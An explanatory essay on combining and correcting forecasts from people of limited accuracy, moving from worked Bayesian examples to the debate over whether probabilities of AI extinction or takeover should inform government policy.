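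Suppose Tom, whose prior is even, asks an expert whether an event will happen. She gets 45% of such questions right and he gets 35%, whether the true answer is yes or no. Their mistakes are independent, and Tom knows all of this.

If she says yes, the chance of the event falls from 50% to 45%, so her yes is evidence that it won't happen. Tom's own yes would be stronger evidence of this, because it would lower the chance to 35%. She is the better judge, but Tom could learn more from his own first thought, because he would be right 65% of the time by believing the opposite of it, compared with only 55% if he did the same with her answer.

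He combines the two opinions by multiplying their odds. If both are yes, the odds are 45/55 × 35/65, or about 0.44 to 1, which is a 31% chance.

| Expert says | Tom first thinks | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 40% |
| No | No | 69% |

When Tom and the better forecaster disagree, he should side with her, since she is right in 60% of those cases. Oddly, his disagreement is evidence for her answer. When they agree, they are probably both wrong.

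Elga describes a related effect. If a friend has been wrong often enough on neighbouring issues, learning that she disagrees should make a person more confident in his original view.

It is hard to know that someone's error rate is this high, though. Someone who answers a hundred questions by tossing a coin will get between 45 and 55 right nearly three times in four, so a score of 45 is no reason to start believing the opposite of what a forecaster says. A 45% success rate would be two standard deviations below chance only after about four hundred questions.

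Reversing an expert's answers can also go wrong when her errors aren't symmetric. Most of Marta's yeses on the hundred AI questions were wrong, but an event she said yes to was still twice as likely to happen as the average event, so Tom shouldn't count her yes as evidence for no.

### Five possible answers

Suppose a question has five possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. The expert is right 40% of the time, and her wrong answers are spread evenly across the other four. If she names B, its chance rises from 20% to 40%, and each of the others falls to 15%.

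Like the periods that Ines names, B is the best guess but probably false. It can still be well worth acting on. At fair odds for a blind guess, a bet of 1 on the right answer returns 5. Her answer has a 40% chance of being right, so betting on it returns 2 on average.

If Tom is right 25% of the time and names D while the expert names B, then B has a 38% chance, D has 19%, and the other three answers have 14% each. D is slightly less likely than it was before either of them spoke. If they both name B, its chance is 47%, and if two independent experts as good as the first both name B, it is 64%. So when there are five choices, agreement among people who are usually wrong can make an answer probably true, although on the yes/no question it made the answer less likely.

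All this depends on her errors being spread evenly. Suppose instead that she has a favourite answer, A, which might be "not before 2040". She always says A when A is true. When another answer is true, she recognises it a quarter of the time and otherwise says A. She is still right on 40% of questions, but her answer is true only 25% of the time when it is A and always true when it is anything else. Tom couldn't learn this from her overall accuracy, but he should hardly move when she gives her usual answer and should believe her completely when she gives any other.

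### A date

Suppose Tom is estimating the date of a milestone. His prior, perhaps based on how long earlier technologies took, is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years, so he gives about a two-thirds chance to a date between 2035 and 2055. The errors in the expert's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 years, and those in Tom's own estimates have a standard deviation of 20 years. All the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nobody tends to guess too early or too late.

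The best estimate is then a weighted average. Each source's weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which is 1/100 for the prior, 1/100 for the expert and 1/400 for Tom's own estimate. If the expert says 2033 and Tom's estimate is 2060, the average is about 2041. The table also shows the results if the expert and Tom are both five times better at forecasting, or five times worse.

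| Expert's error | Tom's error | Weight of prior | Weight of expert | Weight of Tom | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 3% | 78% | 19% | 2039 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 44% | 44% | 11% | 2041 |
| 50 years | 100 years | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2045 |

The expert's errors are always half the size of Tom's, so she gets four times his weight. Comparative skill determines how to divide the weight among people, but the total weight to divide, and so how far Tom should move from his prior, depends on absolute skill. A listener who knew only that the expert was twice as accurate as he was couldn't tell whether to adopt her date or ignore her.

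Whether an error is large or small in "absolute" terms here depends on how much Tom already knew. A poor forecaster can teach more to someone who knows less beforehand. If Tom's prior had a standard deviation of 50 years, errors of 10 and 20 years would be small, and the prior would keep only 3% of the weight.

The four-to-one ratio also assumes independent errors. If Tom got his date by half-remembering something the expert had said, his error is her error plus some noise of his own. If his total error is still 20 years, his estimate deserves no weight, because it contains no information that hers doesn't. Her estimate and the prior would then get half the weight each. Most laypeople's dates for AI milestones presumably come indirectly from experts, so in practice Tom's share is probably closer to zero than to 11%.

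The assumption that nobody leans early or late also matters. If Tom knew that the expert's dates tended to be five years too late, he could subtract five years before using them. If he didn't know, his own estimate would include half of her bias.

### Eleven forecasters

Consulting more people can make forecasts worse if each person is right less than half the time. If eleven independent judges each get 45% of yes/no questions right, their majority is right only 37% of the time, and with 101 judges this falls to about 16%. If each judge gets 55% right, the majority is right 63% of the time with eleven judges and about 84% with 101.

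Elga accepts that many other people's opinions can swamp a person's own in this way. Some people object that one's own careful thought should count for more than a hundredth when 99 equally good judges have considered the question. He answers that if 99 people equally good at arithmetic get a different answer to a sum, one should clearly become extremely confident in theirs. But he means equals who have assessed the question independently, and AI forecasters are less independent of one another than people who do a sum separately.

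Suppose the evidence everyone reads is helpful on half of all questions, and each judge is right on 80% of those. On the other half it is misleading, and each judge is right on 30%. Each judge is right 55% of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven judges is right on 99% of the first half and 8% of the second, so it is right 53% of the time overall, slightly less often than a single judge.

Dates work in a similar way. Suppose each forecaster's error of 10 years is made up of an error common to everyone, with a standard deviation of 6 years, and one of her own, with a standard deviation of 8. (The squares add up, 36 + 64 = 100.) The average of their estimates has these errors:

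| Number of forecasters | Error if all errors are independent | Error if 6 years of it is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 11 | 3 years | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 6 years |

However many forecasters Tom adds, the group should always count for less than three independent ones. If he wrongly treated eleven of them as independent, he would give his prior 8% of the weight when it should get 29%.

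Expecting slow progress looks like an error of this kind. Combining the forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy overall but could not remove this error, because correcting an error that forecasters share requires knowing its direction.

### Correcting the forecaster's numbers

Marta's record on the hundred AI questions shows that both of her probabilities were too high. Suppose Tom replaces her 70% with 40% and her 40% with 11.4%, the rates at which those events happened. The squared errors then total 12 × 0.36 + 18 × 0.16, or 7.2, on the thirty questions she marked 70%, and 8 × 0.785 + 62 × 0.013, or about 7.1, on the other seventy. The Brier score falls from 0.227 to 0.143, which is better than the 0.16 from forecasting the base rate every time.

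Tom can do this with only the tally, without knowing anything about AI. The same correction changes his own forecast on every question from 60% to 20%, the base rate, and cuts his score from 0.32 to 0.16. Marta led him by 0.093 before the corrections and by 0.017 afterwards. Most of her lead came from errors that anyone with both records could have removed. The remaining 0.017 comes from her sorting of the questions, which Tom can't match.

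A forecaster below the bar can therefore give a listener enough information to get above it. But this correction was scored on the same answers used to make it, so its score looks better than it should. Tom could expect a score of about 0.146 on a hundred new questions of the same kind, allowing for luck in the first record. If his record of Marta covered only ten questions, he could expect about 0.177, and he would do as well by working out the base rate from those ten.

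The new questions also have to be like the old ones. Suppose AI companies speed up and twice as many events happen the next year. Of the thirty events that Marta marks 70%, 24 happen, and of the seventy that she marks 40%, 16 happen.

| Source of the forecasts | Score in the first year | Score when events are twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, uncorrected | 0.227 | 0.195 |
| Marta, corrected from the first year | 0.143 | 0.229 |
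| First year's base rate, always saying 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The correction now makes her forecasts worse. Someone who lowered every excitable forecaster's predictions of AI progress in 2022, because earlier excitement had come to nothing, would have made this mistake. Someone who now raises every cautious forecaster's predictions may make the opposite mistake if progress slows.

### When the decision cannot wait

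Every calculation so far has used an error rate, but nobody has an error rate for forecasts of whether AI will kill or overpower humanity. Such forecasts already appear in arguments about what governments should do. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in a call for action, and that Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can, and says they should probably slow down now.

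Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, argued against using such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those who doubt it.
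2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, to a theory that yields it, or to her own record of accuracy.
3. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events, no adequate theory and no relevant record.
4. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

Asteroid impact is their example of a risk that passes. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, because the system is purely physical. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Even a perfect record of forecasting elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing.

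The forecasts also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor add that combining these numbers may not help, since most forecasters may share the same biases. For instance, people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A shared bias is like the earlier common error of six years, except that nobody knows its size.

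#### Can a record show that someone exaggerates small risks?

A thought experiment forms part of the argument for the third premise. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G also knows the true probabilities but never states one below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one can tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate small risks.

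That goes too far, because most of the trillion comes from giving F and G different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the tiny gap between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough under the Brier score, and only about 800 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%. A simpler check is to see how often events happen when a forecaster gives them a 1% chance. If she gives that chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the probability of that would be about 5% if her forecasts were right. People do sometimes forecast hundreds of questions.

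This doesn't help the extinction forecasts, though, because the 300 events would have to be of a different kind, such as coups or earthquakes. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of coups may or may not exaggerate the chance of losing control of AI. The lack of similar events is the strong part of the argument, and the scoring problem adds little.

#### What follows from a worthless forecast

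The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the view that degrees of belief are probabilities to update on evidence. This seems unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object only to using these particular forecasts as a basis for public policy.

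A better Bayesian objection is that an uninformative forecast leaves Tom at his prior, not at zero. He nearly stayed there with the expert whose errors were 50 years. If the extinction forecasts are worthless, a government is likewise left with whatever it would have thought without them, which could be 0.01% or 5%. The essay gives reasons to discount high forecasts, but discounting them doesn't show that the risk is low. Anyone who calls the risk negligible is also making a forecast, and has no better record.

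Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. According to the essay, restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Englander asked what justified that confidence if uncertainty counts against confidence in either direction. He accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

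Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as part of their answer, that only those who want to limit other people's freedom have to justify their numbers. They therefore leave aside the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a principle about when the state may use force, and it could be right even if the high estimates were accurate. But it doesn't help a government work out what will happen, and it is less persuasive if leaving things alone could also do great harm to people who never agreed to it.

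They wrote that anyone who trusts these numbers should trust the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', since earlier research had found that trained generalists predict better than specialists. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores that put the experts ahead on AI. This is a reason to drop the preference for superforecasters, but not to switch to the experts' 3%, because short-run accuracy did not predict forecasters' views on long-run risk.

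Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, and say that skill in predicting when AI systems reach some milestones is evidence of skill in predicting others. But they think the questions are often too narrow to matter. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by results on graduate exams. So the questions on which Tom could correct a forecaster's numbers are usually not the ones a government most wants answered.

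#### Policies that don't depend on the number

Unreliable probabilities matter most when a policy is expensive. If it is cheap, a government may not need to know which forecast is right. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and that a certain policy would prevent it. If the policy costs 1, it is worth having whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% are both above that, so the policy is worth having on either forecast. If the policy costs 20, the chance has to be above 2%, so whether it is worth having depends on which forecast is right.

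Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject cost-benefit analysis based on risk probabilities, partly because the effects of the policies are as uncertain as the risk. They recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and a duty to report harmful incidents. They call the general aim resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes.

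They also list policies that don't have this property. Releasing powerful models openly and encouraging competition would help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if the ordinary future is likely enough. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. Anyone who believed that would presumably give the opposite advice. Decisions about these policies therefore depend on the disputed probability, whether or not anybody states it.

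Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to their position. In a guide to their newsletter, *At a glance*, they still list the 2024 essay among their foundational ones. In May 2026 they answered the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They said that restrictions need a stronger justification when they rest on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, when they burden people who did not cause the harm, and when they bypass the normal processes of government. But they think voluntary testing of models before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

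#### Planning without a number

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts in the same way, to decide which futures to prepare for. A scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would matter a great deal, and would catch the government unready. Forecasters don't need to give a precise probability for this, but somebody still has to judge what is plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't plan for an alien invasion, and that is because governments think it very unlikely. The scenario method only requires forecasters to judge whether a risk is something like "more than negligible", but the two sides disagree about whether the risk of extinction is.

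Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that depend on what the government does. A minister who hears that some event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular law would change that chance. A reader of the 2024 essay took this point further, arguing that we can ask how great the risk from asteroids is if nobody acts, but that AI has no clear equivalent. It exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Christiano's coin flip is at least conditional on people building AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also expects the risk to remain very high with realistic policies, but we would have to know how high to judge how much those policies help.

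RAND also proposes deciding in advance which observations would make a government reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, AI systems that can finish software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI doing more than half of the work of AI research. Detecting these events takes measurement, not forecasting skill, so a government could use such triggers even if every forecaster were poor. Choosing the triggers is harder, because if a government needs two years to prepare its response, a trigger that goes off one year before the harm is too late. Christiano thinks that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, so they would set very different triggers.
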